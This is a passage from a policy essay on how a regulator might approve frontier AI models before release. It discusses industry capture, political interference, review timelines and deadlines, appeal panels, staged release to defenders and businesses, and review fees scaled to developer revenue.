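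Staff who know the industry well may also come to see its problems as the industry does. California will consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are realistic, but they also have an interest in standards their employers can meet. A regulator could take their advice on how to test a model but give them no vote on the acceptance threshold.

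Political pressure is harder to deal with. A president or governor could press an agency to approve an ally's model, to block a critic's, or to ignore a danger because a rival country was catching up. Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, although Illinois passed its law anyway. Fixed terms for officials, written thresholds and published reasons would make interference easier to see, and courts could overturn a decision that had no basis in the evidence. Having more than one authority also helps, as when China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

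A regulator that took a year over each model would keep useful systems from doctors, scientists and people who defend computer networks. About seven models a year have recently taken the lead on Epoch AI's index. A team that needed four weeks for each could review them one after another in about 28 weeks. A regulator could therefore review the most capable models, but probably not every minor update from every company.

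A deadline would keep reviews from continuing indefinitely. But if the model were approved automatically when the deadline expired, the developer could gain by answering questions slowly, and if it were refused automatically, the agency could block it by doing nothing. One compromise would pause the deadline while the developer owed the agency evidence, then require the agency to give a reasoned decision once it had all the evidence it had requested. A senior official could allow one short extension but would have to publish the reason.

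Developers would also need a fast way to appeal mistaken decisions. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority for disputes over access, and a separate panel of qualified verifiers for disputes over technical findings. A release authority could use a similar panel. The model would have to stay off the market during the appeal, because a later ruling for the regulator would have little effect if the model's files had already spread. The panel would therefore need to decide in days or weeks.

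Staged release can reduce the delay and the danger. An agency might first allow a model's release to a few hundred network defenders, then to businesses whose identities the developer had checked, and finally to the public. Each stage would have its own threshold and would produce evidence for the next. This works well when the developer can monitor users and withdraw access, but it does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

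Fixed costs favour large companies. A $5 million review would cost a developer 1% of its annual revenue if it earned $500 million, but only 0.01% if it earned $50 billion. The three state frameworks apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require another law. An approval system could avoid that gap by requiring reviews based on what a model can do and charging developers according to their revenue. A small company would then pay nothing for a harmless model, but would face the same threshold as OpenAI or Google if its model could help build a weapon.
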